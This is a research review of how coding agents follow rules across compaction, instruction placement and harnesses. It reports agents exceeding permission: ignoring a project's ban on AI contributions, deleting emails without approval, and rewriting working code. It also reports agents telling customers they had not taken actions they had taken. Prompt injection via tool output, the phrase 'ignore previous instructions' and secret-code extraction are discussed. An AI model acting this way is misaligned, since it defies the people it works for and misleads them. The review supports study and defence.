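An agent that continued may therefore have noticed the rule but decided that the request took precedence. The study also counted local commits and a written pull-request description as a submission, so the agent may have seen nothing wrong with preparing a patch for a person to review. But when a later message quoted the ban and asked agents to withdraw their work, they did so in only 13 of 117 cases, and GPT-5.5 never did. Better loading won't solve this problem. Yang and colleagues recommend that projects enforce such bans outside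 the agent, for example with a required human review or a check that blocks the merge.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

A rule can also reach the model, work for hours and then be lost when the harness compacts the conversation. Most sessions are too short for this. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the load coding agents put on servers, estimates that 9.7% of sessions go through at least one compaction, and that those sessions average 3.7 compactions. The share was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude. Long unattended sessions are most at risk.

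Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what the summaries leave out. Three models working in OpenCode had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no program that merely wraps the original. The harness prompted the model to preserve the user's constraints in its summary. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were still missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule lost in one compaction can't be recovered in later ones.

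Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Compacting the conversation more often did not measurably change the success of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on three sets of long tasks, because an agent can recover its progress from the files it has written. But it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation, and a team that checks only whether the program works would not notice that the rule was lost.

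Summaries of real sessions preserve more. Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 sessions with coding agents. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. "Run the tests before every commit" is an instruction about how to work, so it is among the constraints most likely to be lost if someone only types it into the chat. A language model judged what survived, and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

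A missing rule matters only if the agent then breaks it, which the study of real sessions didn't measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an email agent running on gpt-oss-120b. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

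The summary left out the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and inboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore caused many of the violations, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions with the rule in its context.

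Wang and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which summaries preserved only 17% of constraints on average. That figure probably overstates the danger for coding agents, because it comes mostly from small or open-weight models. Also, two of the three sets of conversations were made by joining separate conversations together, so a summariser could reasonably drop an instruction from the first one as no longer applicable. Introducing a constraint as important helped somewhat, raising its chance of survival from 24.4% to 38.3% with one summariser.

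Keeping the rules out of the summary worked much better. The researchers had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting constraint to a separate list, which they added after each summary. The list retained between 90.3% and 95.1% of constraints, depending on the type of conversation. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. In the main compliance test, however, the model chose between two answers, one of which obeyed the rule.

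Claude Code gives the main CLAUDE.md the same protection by reloading it after compaction, but according to Anthropic, it summarises CLAUDE.md files from subdirectories and rules with a `paths` field along with the rest of the conversation. It restores the text of skills the agent has used, but cuts off the end of long ones and drops the oldest if there are too many, so an important rule should be near the top of a skill. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, reports that after compaction Codex CLI restores its initial context, which should include AGENTS.md.

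The usual advice for long instruction files is to move some rules into files that load only when needed. This keeps irrelevant text out of the input, but in Claude Code those rules can be lost in long sessions. Anthropic recommends removing the `paths` field from any rule that must survive, or moving the rule to the main CLAUDE.md. McMillan's results suggest that loading the extra text does little harm, since compliance was no worse with 500 lines than with 25.

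## System prompt, user message or project file: which rule wins

Yang and colleagues made sure that four coding agents had loaded a project's ban on AI contributions, but the agents almost always did the user's requested work anyway. Developers often respond to such failures by moving the rule to a place they expect the model to prioritize, usually the system prompt.

Moving a rule between the system prompt, user message and project file could change how often the model follows it when no other instruction conflicts with it, or which instruction the model follows when two conflict. These effects need separate tests.

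### Moving a rule that nothing contradicts

Eliav's essay experiment put the rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message, just before the essay task, with the system prompt empty. With 160 rules, the better place depended on the model:

| Model | Change in compliance when the rules moved to the user's message |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
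| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

The changes for Haiku and Gemini Flash are larger than any gap between Markdown and plain text in the same experiment. Eliav also fitted a curve to each model's decline in compliance as the number of rules grew. Haiku's compliance broke down at about 98 rules in the system prompt and 104 in the user's message. For Gemini Flash, the figures were 82 and 46.

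The smaller differences are weak evidence. A gap of 1.8 points is statistically significant only if you count all 12,800 rule checks in each placement as independent, but they come from just 80 responses. Gemini Flash's drop may also have little to do with authority. The model sometimes returned fragments of its planning instead of an essay, and about ten more such responses in one placement could explain the whole drop.

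*SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) compared putting guidelines in the system prompt with putting them in the user prompt, using a research agent that improves its own prompt. A language model reads the record of the agent's work and adds guidelines, such as advice to try synonyms when a search finds little. The agent had higher accuracy on its tasks with guidelines in the system prompt and fewer errors with them in the user prompt. Neither measure shows how often the agent followed a guideline, and an agent can avoid errors by attempting less. The models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also now old.

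The main experiment in *Harness-IF* gives compliance rates for all five places where a coding agent can find a rule:

| Place | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Tool description | 83.1% |
| Project file | 79.1% |
| Skill description | 78.6% |
| System prompt | 73.6% |
| User's message | 54.5% |

Huang and colleagues put different rules in different places, so these results don't reliably rank the places. Every rule in the user's message was against-prior, while the other places had a mixture. Against-prior rules averaged about 72% across the twelve models, so those in the user's message did unusually badly, but they may have been harder to follow. One rule appeared in both a project file and a skill description. Agents followed it in all 144 verdicts when it was in the project file and in 67% of 103 verdicts when it was in the skill description, but the tasks were also different.

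Anthropic says that text in the system prompt carries more weight with Claude. These results don't support that claim when nothing contradicts the rule. One Claude model did better with the rules in the user's message, and another did equally well with them in either place. However, Anthropic was describing Claude Code's output styles, which none of the experiments tested.

### Swapping two rules that contradict each other

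Huang and colleagues studied conflicts in a separate pilot with nine models and 916 runs. Every run gave the agent two incompatible style rules, each in a different one of the five places, and a program checked which rule the agent followed.

Such a test can easily mislead. Suppose the project file requires a comment on every function and the system prompt forbids comments. If the agent writes comments in 90% of runs, the project file may outrank the system prompt, or the agent may tend to write comments regardless of where each rule appears. Swapping the rules in half of the runs, so that the system prompt requires comments and the project file forbids them, separates the two explanations. An agent that writes comments 90% of the time regardless will comply with the project file in 90% of runs in one half and 10% in the other. The average is 50%, so the project file no longer appears to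 have an advantage.

The pilot counterbalanced all four of its pairs of rules, with 458 runs in each direction. For each model, Huang and colleagues ranked the five places by how often the model followed the rule placed there. The system prompt, the project file and the user's message tied with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions averaged 3.78 and skill descriptions 4.56.

They also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into strengths. If place i has strength sᵢ and place j has strength sⱼ, then:

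P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The strengths were 0.65 for the project file, 0.60 for the user's message, 0.57 for the system prompt, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. By this estimate, a rule in the project file beats a contradictory one in the system prompt only 52% of the time, but beats one in a tool description about 76% of the time and one in a skill description about 87% of the time.

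Neither recency nor the ranking of roles explains this order, since the user's message would win outright if models followed whatever they read last, and the system prompt would if they followed the ranking. A tie between the project file and the user's message is less surprising, because harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI deliver both under the user role.

The three-way tie doesn't prove that the three places have equal authority. If a model sticks to its habits regardless of placement, counterbalancing gives each place half of the wins, just as equal authority would. Placement had some effect in the pilot, since tool and skill descriptions clearly lost, but a smaller advantage could have gone unnoticed. The pilot produced only 889 usable outcomes, or about 90 for each of the ten possible pairings of places. Only six of the nine models individually reproduced the overall order,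 and the team ran one direction of every swap before the other.

Agents followed most rules in skill descriptions when nothing contradicted them, but those rules were the most likely to be overridden in a conflict. An author who expects a rule to conflict with other instructions should therefore put it outside the skill description.

### A second experiment in which project files lose

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for project files. The benchmark runs coding agents in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid harnesses. A supplementary set, OctoBench-Conflict, has 32 cases, each with one contradiction between two sources. A language model judge decided which source the agent had followed. The table compares how often agents followed each source, averaged over eight models, with the estimates from the pilot.

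| Contest | Ding and colleagues: average | Range across models | Huang and colleagues: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt beats project file | 76% | 61–94% | 48% |
| User's request beats project file | 82% | 67–96% | 49% |
| User's request beats system prompt | 50% | 40–64% | 51% |

In both experiments, neither the system prompt nor the user's request had the advantage on average, but results varied widely in OctoBench-Conflict. The next table shows how often each model followed the system prompt when the user asked for the opposite of one of its rules: a ban on emoji, a 300-word limit on replies, or a ban on a Git command that discards work.

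| Model | Emoji | Length | Git command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0% | 60% | 25% |

MiniMax-M2.1 always followed the user on emoji and length and always followed the system prompt on the Git command, so it doesn't consistently rank one source above the other. It may have refused the Git command because the command is destructive, rather than because the system prompt forbade it. Ding and colleagues describe no cases in which the system prompt orders the command and the user forbids it, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

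The same problem could explain the disagreement over project files. If the project files in these cases mostly contained rules that models tend to break anyway, models would follow any source that contradicted those rules. The system prompts in the published examples also use emphatic phrases such as "ABSOLUTELY FORBIDDEN", and models might follow them over a project rule because the project rule is worded more mildly.

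Other differences between the experiments seem less likely to be the main cause:

- **Sample size.** The percentages for system prompts against project files fit about 18 runs per model, which suggests six cases with three runs each. That is very few. But all eight models favoured the other source over the project file in both contests, so random variation between runs is a poor explanation. The models did all face the same few cases, and a bias in the cases would push every model the same way.
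- **Models.** The experiments had no model in common. Several in the pilot were direct successors of those in OctoBench-Conflict, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Newer training could have raised the standing of project files, although nobody has tested this by running both generations on the same cases.
- **Harness.** Kilo and Droid read AGENTS.md, while Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and adds its own preamble. The conflict results combine whatever harnesses produced them, so they can't show whether one was responsible.
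- **Scoring.** The pilot used programs and OctoBench-Conflict used a judge. A judge can make mistakes, but it could hardly mistake a reply full of emoji for one without any, and errors alone would be unlikely to favour the same side in every model.

The pilot is better evidence about placement because it swapped the rules, although it covers only four style conflicts. OctoBench-Conflict has more varied cases, and its result resembles the one for the ban on AI contributions, where models almost always followed the user's request over a project rule. McMillan's contradictory rule in AGENTS.md doesn't settle the question either, because both rules reached the model in project files. Developers therefore can't be sure whether a model will follow a project rule or a user request that contradicts it.

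### An outdated file against the code

A project file can conflict with existing code as well as with other instructions. Suppose a team replaces print statements with a logging library but leaves "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with this kind of mismatch. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite and a request for a new feature. To add the feature, the agent had to choose four or five times between the convention in the file and the one in the existing code. Each convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so this experiment was counterbalanced too.

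Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI ran GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total. The sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagree, and to list each disagreement in its final reply.

| Measure | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
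|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code alone | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI alone | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which the tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two runs, but in 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file, deleting a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

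Xu and Wu attribute this to source authority, since the code reaches the model only as tool output, which ranks lower. The effect doesn't require Claude Code's capitalised preamble, because Codex CLI has no such text and followed the file even more often.

The results fit this explanation, but they fit others too. The line in the file was a command, while the existing code was only an example. A new employee might also follow a written rule over old code that contradicted it, without any training on message roles. To separate the role from the form, an experiment could paste the code into the user's message or leave the instruction file for the agent to open with a file-reading tool, but Xu and Wu did neither.

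The success of the extra sentence doesn't show what caused the original behaviour, because an agent that follows explicit instructions would have changed its behaviour whatever the cause. The sentence also combined a rule of precedence with an order to report conflicts. Reporting alone was not enough for Claude Code, which had already reported the conflicts and still followed the file. Codex CLI had rarely mentioned them, so the order to report them may have contributed to its improvement.

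The sentence could also cause harm, because teams sometimes write down a new convention before converting their old code. In a project halfway through a move from print to logging, the file would be right and most of the code would be out of date. An agent with the extra sentence would presumably keep adding print statements. The file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so the experiment measured the benefit of the sentence but not this harm. A team that adopts the sentence should name any migration in progress as an exception. The rule "Run the tests before every commit" should be safe in either case, since code doesn't normally contradict it.

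### How consistently models follow the ranking

If source authority explains what Xu and Wu observed, models must rank instructions above tool output fairly consistently. But in earlier work, *Control Illusion* (2026), Geng, Li and colleagues found that formal priority labels often failed to determine which instruction a model followed, while social cues such as expertise worked better. A model could have learned from ordinary human writing to defer to experts, before any training on message roles. If so, a lower-ranking message could gain influence by claiming to come from an expert.

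*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is a more recent and much broader study. It ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 conflicts of two kinds. In one, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, such as a banned word. In the other, a user requests an ordinary task, such as a summary of emails, and a tool's output contains an instruction the user never gave. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranking requirement. Programs scored most cases, and a language model judge helped with the rest.

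| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models followed the ranking almost perfectly in these tests, while Qwen 3 nearly always obeyed the instruction in the tool output. Grok's scores show that a model that handles conflicting user instructions well may not do as well with those in tool output. Models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of comparable cases without a conflict, so inability to do the tasks explains few of the failures. Refusals also explain few of the successes, since the model had fully or substantially completed the user's task in about 96% of a sample of 10,000 passes from the tool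 cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested on both this benchmark and OctoBench-Conflict. It followed the system prompt in 91.3% of McCauley and colleagues' conflicts with users, but in only 57.9% of those that Ding and colleagues wrote. One possible explanation is that many of McCauley and colleagues' system prompts contained little more than a one-line persona and the rule, whereas a coding harness adds pages of other instructions. Another is that the users in OctoBench-Conflict gave reasons for their requests, such as being unable to read English. The results depend so heavily on the cases that neither benchmark can provide a single figure for how often models follow the system prompt over the user.

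Compliance depended heavily on what the higher-ranking source required. Models kept to a system prompt's limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A developer who wants an agent to use no tools would do better to remove them than to forbid them. In the tool cases, models were fairly good at protecting information (80.3%) but poor at preserving the form of the reply (49.8%). For example, they followed an instruction in an email to switch languages more than half of the time.

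Stricter wording also raised compliance. McCauley and colleagues wrote the same system rules at several levels of strictness. When users openly asked for a violation, compliance was 78.3% with a plain statement of the rule and 93.2% with added clauses that included an order to ignore attempts to override it. A third version also required a scripted refusal and scored 85.0%, but a model that kept the rule could still fail this version by getting the script wrong.

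For tool output, a detailed warning about hidden instructions raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the benefit varied by model. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. Stating the precedence explicitly helped on average here, as it did with outdated project files, so an author should state it even where the model's training already implies it. Wallace and colleagues found in 2024 that a written ranking did far less than training, and some models, such as Nova 2 Lite, still gain little from one.

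### Losing a rule over a long conversation

A model can break a higher-ranking rule without deciding that the lower-ranking one matters more. Kariyappa and Suh took conflicts between system prompts and user messages from an existing benchmark and put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two instructions. Whenever a model broke the system prompt's rule, a second model read its written reasoning to identify whether it first went wrong in identifying the instructions, resolving the conflict or carrying out the decision.

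Longer conversations generally led to more violations, but the cause differed between models. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly found both instructions and chose the wrong one. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to mention the system prompt's rule at all. In conflicts over protected information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reasoned correctly and then broke the rule in its reply. In one example from the paper, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then revealed the code while rewriting its instructions as pseudocode. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, so these causes are less certain than the violations.

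Distance had an extreme effect in one demonstration. The system prompt required Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet it could still find the rule when asked directly, because it answered almost perfectly at every length when Kariyappa and Suh asked whether the request conflicted with its instructions.

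This is consistent with the tie in the *Harness-IF* pilot, which compared where rules were placed but did not vary the amount of conversation between them. It also means that distance can lead a model to follow a recent request over a rule in the system prompt, even if the model ranks the system prompt higher. Moving a rule from the project file to the system prompt would not help, since both come at the start of the input.

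A more effective method has the model draft a reply, check it against the higher-ranking instructions and rewrite it if necessary. Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, this reduced violations of ordinary rules in long conversations by 81% to 99%. A fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy, placed after the user's message, also helped with ordinary rules, though less.

The review has drawbacks. It raised Gemma's median response time by 48%, even when there was nothing to correct. In the tests about protected information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised unnecessary warnings on 20.8% of harmless requests, while the other two models raised none. The review also protects less against deliberate attacks. It reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by only 30% when the attacker revised each attempt after seeing the last reply.

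## Does a rule keep its effect when the harness changes?

A team may find a wording and a place for a rule that work in Claude Code, then use the same instruction file in Codex CLI or OpenCode because some developers prefer those tools. Each harness determines whether the model receives the file, when, in which role and alongside which other instructions, so the agent may start breaking the rule even though nobody has edited it.

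### What each harness does with the same file

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most in versions from July 2026. The table covers seven that load instruction files automatically. The row for Claude Code follows Anthropic's current documentation because the study used a source snapshot from March.

| Harness | Files it looks for | If it finds several | Files in subfolders |
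|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md; AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md | Joins them | Load when the agent works there |
| Codex CLI | AGENTS.md | Joins them from the project root to the working directory | No automatic loading below the working directory |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | Joins global, extension and project files | Arrive with tool output |
| Mistral Vibe | AGENTS.md | Includes both the user's and the project's | Load when the agent reads a file there |
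| OpenCode | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or CONTEXT.md | Uses the first file name it finds | Load when the agent reads a file there |
| Hermes | HERMES.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules | Uses the first it finds | Arrive with tool output |
| OpenHands | AGENTS.md and .cursorrules | Loads both | Load as rules for that folder |

Suppose a project has the rule "Run the tests before every commit" in AGENTS.md and an older CLAUDE.md without it. Codex CLI, Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load the rule. Claude Code by default loads only CLAUDE.md, so its model doesn't receive the rule unless the team deletes that file or imports AGENTS.md into it. Gemini CLI loads neither file. Hermes loads AGENTS.md, but would stop if somebody added a HERMES.md.

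Harnesses that read AGENTS.md also differ in which other files they accept and how much text they load. Codex CLI accepts an AGENTS.override.md, which Claude Code ignores, so a stricter test rule in that file would reach only Codex CLI. Claude Code loads a top-level CLAUDE.md whole unless it exceeds 4 MiB, while Codex CLI has a default total limit of 32 KiB. Claude Code's limit is lower for a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, at 40,000 characters for a model with a 200,000-token window. If the file is longer, Claude Code sends only the beginning, with an instruction to read the rest.

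A harness can also reject a file because of what it contains. Hermes scans every instruction file for phrases typical of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds one. A team that writes "Treat 'ignore previous instructions' as an attack" could therefore lose both that warning and its test rule. Gemini CLI instead checks whether the user has marked the folder as trusted.

Rules in subfolders may load late or not at all. If a developer starts Codex CLI at the top of a project, it doesn't automatically load `payments/AGENTS.md`. Claude Code loads that file once the agent opens something in `payments/` with its file-reading tool, but it loads `payments/CLAUDE.md` when the agent reads, writes or edits a file there. If the agent creates a file in `payments/` without first reading one there, it could finish that file before a rule in AGENTS.md loads, while the same rule in CLAUDE.md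 would load when the agent wrote the file.

### The same text in different company

Even when every harness loads the file, models can receive it under different roles. Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Pi put the top-level file in the system prompt, while Claude Code and Codex CLI put it in a user message. Gemini CLI and Hermes attach subfolder files to tool output, which usually has the least authority. A rule in a payments subfolder could therefore have less authority than a general rule in the top-level file, although its author probably meant it to take precedence.

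The text around the file varies just as much. Claude Code adds a preamble with an instruction to obey the file, while OpenHands encloses text from the repository in markers that label it untrusted. Mistral Vibe's system prompt explicitly ranks the sources of instructions, from highest to lowest: instructions that nobody can override, the user, the project's AGENTS.md, the user's personal AGENTS.md, the built-in defaults, skills and external data. In Mistral Vibe, a user's request to "skip the tests" therefore outranks the project's test rule. The project file also outranks the user's personal file, whereas Claude Code doesn't specify which of the two takes priority.

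Built-in prompts can support a rule or contradict it. The prompts for Claude Code, OpenCode and Hermes forbid commits that the user hasn't asked for. Mistral Vibe's prompt had a similar ban in April 2026, but by July it explained how to commit and required a co-author credit. Codex CLI's instructions for the GPT-5.6 models don't mention commits. A project rule that says "commit after each completed step" would therefore contradict the built-in prompt in Claude Code and meet no opposition in Codex CLI. (Claude Code has a setting, `includeGitInstructions`, that turns its own Git guidance off.)

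None of these prompts contradicts the test rule, but they can still affect how often it applies. An agent that waits for permission to commit may finish a task without committing, so the rule never applies. Two harnesses could then have different numbers of violations even if their agents ran the tests before the same share of commits.

Changing the model can change the built-in prompt. OpenCode chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's name. The fallback prompt, used for models without a dedicated one, requires answers of fewer than four lines, while the prompt for Claude models does not. A project rule that asks for full explanations would therefore conflict with the built-in prompt only on some models. Codex CLI can download new prompts for each model from OpenAI's server, so the built-in prompt can change even if a team stays on the same version of the program.

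*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gave four coding agents, each with a different model, the same file containing two rules that clashed on the assigned tasks. Three agents followed the task and one followed the rule.

### OctoBench and its three harnesses

OctoBench has the most data on rule-following across several coding harnesses. Its conflict set, in which models followed other sources over project files, is separate from its main benchmark. For the main benchmark, Ding and colleagues wrote 217 tasks with 7,098 yes-or-no checks, about 33 per task. Most checks concern formats, styles and policies, while others test whether the agent did the requested work. Eight models ran each task three times, and three language model judges scored the results.

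The table gives the all-rules rate, with the average share of checks passed in brackets.

| Model | Claude Code | Kilo | Droid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% (84.4%) | 20.0% (89.3%) | 40.2% (94.6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 18.6% (82.8%) | 16.5% (87.0%) | 15.4% (92.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% (80.9%) | 4.4% (80.9%) | 7.8% (84.7%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% (80.9%) | 15.2% (84.6%) | 12.0% (89.7%) |
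| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.4% (79.6%) | 5.0% (79.9%) | 8.7% (87.0%) |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 13.9% (80.1%) | 7.0% (80.2%) | 7.7% (84.7%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.0% (79.9%) | 4.5% (81.5%) | 3.4% (84.2%) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 10.8% (79.2%) | 3.7% (80.8%) | 5.2% (85.4%) |

Ding and colleagues conclude that changing the harness remains a major source of variation for most models. The table can't establish that, because the harnesses ran different tasks. For example, only the Claude Code tasks tested skills, and the Droid tasks didn't test saved notes about a project's progress.

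The tasks were also split very unevenly among the harnesses. The overall averages match the figures for each harness if roughly 179 tasks ran in Claude Code, 25 in Kilo and 13 in Droid. Each Droid task would then account for almost 8 percentage points of a model's Droid score. With 13 tasks, the margin of error on Opus 4.5's 40.2% in Droid could be as large as 27 points either way, a range that includes its results in both other harnesses.

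Skills probably account for part of the pattern. The skill checks test whether the agent opened a skill, chose the right one and followed its steps, so an agent that never opens the skill can fail all three. Opus 4.5 passed every skill check in 58.5% of the relevant sessions, and MiniMax-M2.1 did so in 12.3%. Models did considerably better with saved project notes.

Failures of this kind would help explain why Opus 4.5 had more perfect sessions than its average pass rate would suggest. Across all three harnesses, it passed 85.6% of checks. If its lapses were independent, it would pass all 33 checks in about 0.6% of sessions (0.856³³), but it did so in 28.1%. Mixing easy and hard checks within each session can't explain the difference, because for a given average pass rate, unequal odds make a perfect session less likely. The lapses must have clustered in some sessions, either because those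 tasks were harder or because one mistake caused several failures.

The same figures show that the failures were concentrated in some sessions. Opus 4.5 failed an average of 14.4% of checks, but 28.1% of its sessions had no failures. In the other 71.9%, it therefore failed about 20% of the checks on average, or six or seven out of 33.

Clustering also explains how seven of the eight models could pass more checks in Droid than in Claude Code yet have fewer perfect sessions there. In sessions where Opus 4.5 made at least one mistake, it failed about 22% of the checks in Claude Code and 9% in Droid. MiniMax-M2.1's figures were similar, at 21% and 9%, but it made at least one mistake in a larger share of its Droid sessions. Droid looks like either the best or one of the worst harnesses for MiniMax-M2.1, depending on the measure, and the different tasks could account for either result.

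### The same rules in five small harnesses

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran a fairer comparison in a simulated bank. Four open-weight models handled the same 156 customer cases in five harnesses built for the experiment. The rules came from a 1,746-word manual and covered matters such as fee refunds, customer identity and the 14 days a customer has to withdraw from a loan. A program scored the agent's actions and messages. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

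| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks everything up first, then asks the model for one decision | 88.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Lets the model call tools, with the whole manual in the system prompt | 84.6% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| The same, but the model must search for rules | 89.7% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Tools and manual, plus a long customer history | 85.9% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
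| Tools and manual, plus a reviewer | 92.9% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 92.3% |

The best and worst harnesses were 11.5 points apart for the Qwen model and 1.9 points apart for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Qwen ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. A test of whether the harness affected some models more than others fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so these differences may partly reflect chance.

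The search harness is a useful test of loading rules on demand. Across all four models, agents broke a rule in 10.3% of sessions where the search returned a relevant section and in 17.1% of sessions where it didn't. The sessions where the search failed may also have been harder, but the result fits the evidence from coding agents that a rule has little chance of working if it is never in the model's context.

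The reviewer gave the clearest improvement. It was the same model, given the manual and the conversation, and the harness let it block any proposed action or message. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of sessions, and agents were no more likely to withhold something the customer was entitled to. This took about 1.8 times as many input tokens. Ding and colleagues found a related benefit in Claude Code, where listing the checks a model had failed raised its all-rules rate on another attempt by 7 to 17 points.

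Some rules failed regardless of the harness. Agents handled the 14-day withdrawal period correctly in only 67% to 71% of cases with each one, mainly because they miscounted days. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it made the same mistake. This supports the view that a rule's content can matter more than its presentation. Huyut sensibly recommends calculating dates in ordinary code.

The harness also affected how accurately the agent reported its actions. In 26% of sessions with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. The share was 41% in the harness that asked for one decision, where the model had to list its actions before writing its message. In several of those sessions, the model noticed its error in the dates while writing the message, after it had listed the forbidden withdrawal. Anyone who compared harnesses by reading the final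 messages would have counted those violations as correct refusals.

Huyut's experiment shows that a harness can change compliance with identical rules, but it offers little evidence about the differences between Claude Code and Codex CLI because it didn't vary the manual's role or the framing text around it. The models also ran with reasoning turned off, and models that reason before acting might count days more reliably.

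### What nobody has isolated

Several teams have put the same model in different coding harnesses, but most measured whether the agent completed its task rather than whether it followed rules. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. Unusually, they also repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 difficult tasks, changing the harness reversed the outcome of a median of 13% of them, and so did rerunning the same harness.

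Large differences appeared only for particular pairs of model and harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The gap coincided with replies that hit the output limit and that OpenCode did not continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, had a solve rate on the difficult tasks that was 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A team that tested only one of these models would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode affects the other.

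Other comparisons had similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points, but only the largest was clearly more than chance. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared Inspect, a general evaluation framework, with harnesses associated with each model's family. DeepSeek's success rate was 4.4 points higher in its family's harness than in Inspect, GLM's was 6.8 points lower, and there was no clear difference for Claude, GPT or Qwen.

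These results, which don't measure obedience, suggest that harness effects depend on the model and that a comparison needs repeated runs to separate those effects from ordinary variation. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a difference of about 12 points only half the time. OctoBench's samples for Kilo and Droid were even smaller.

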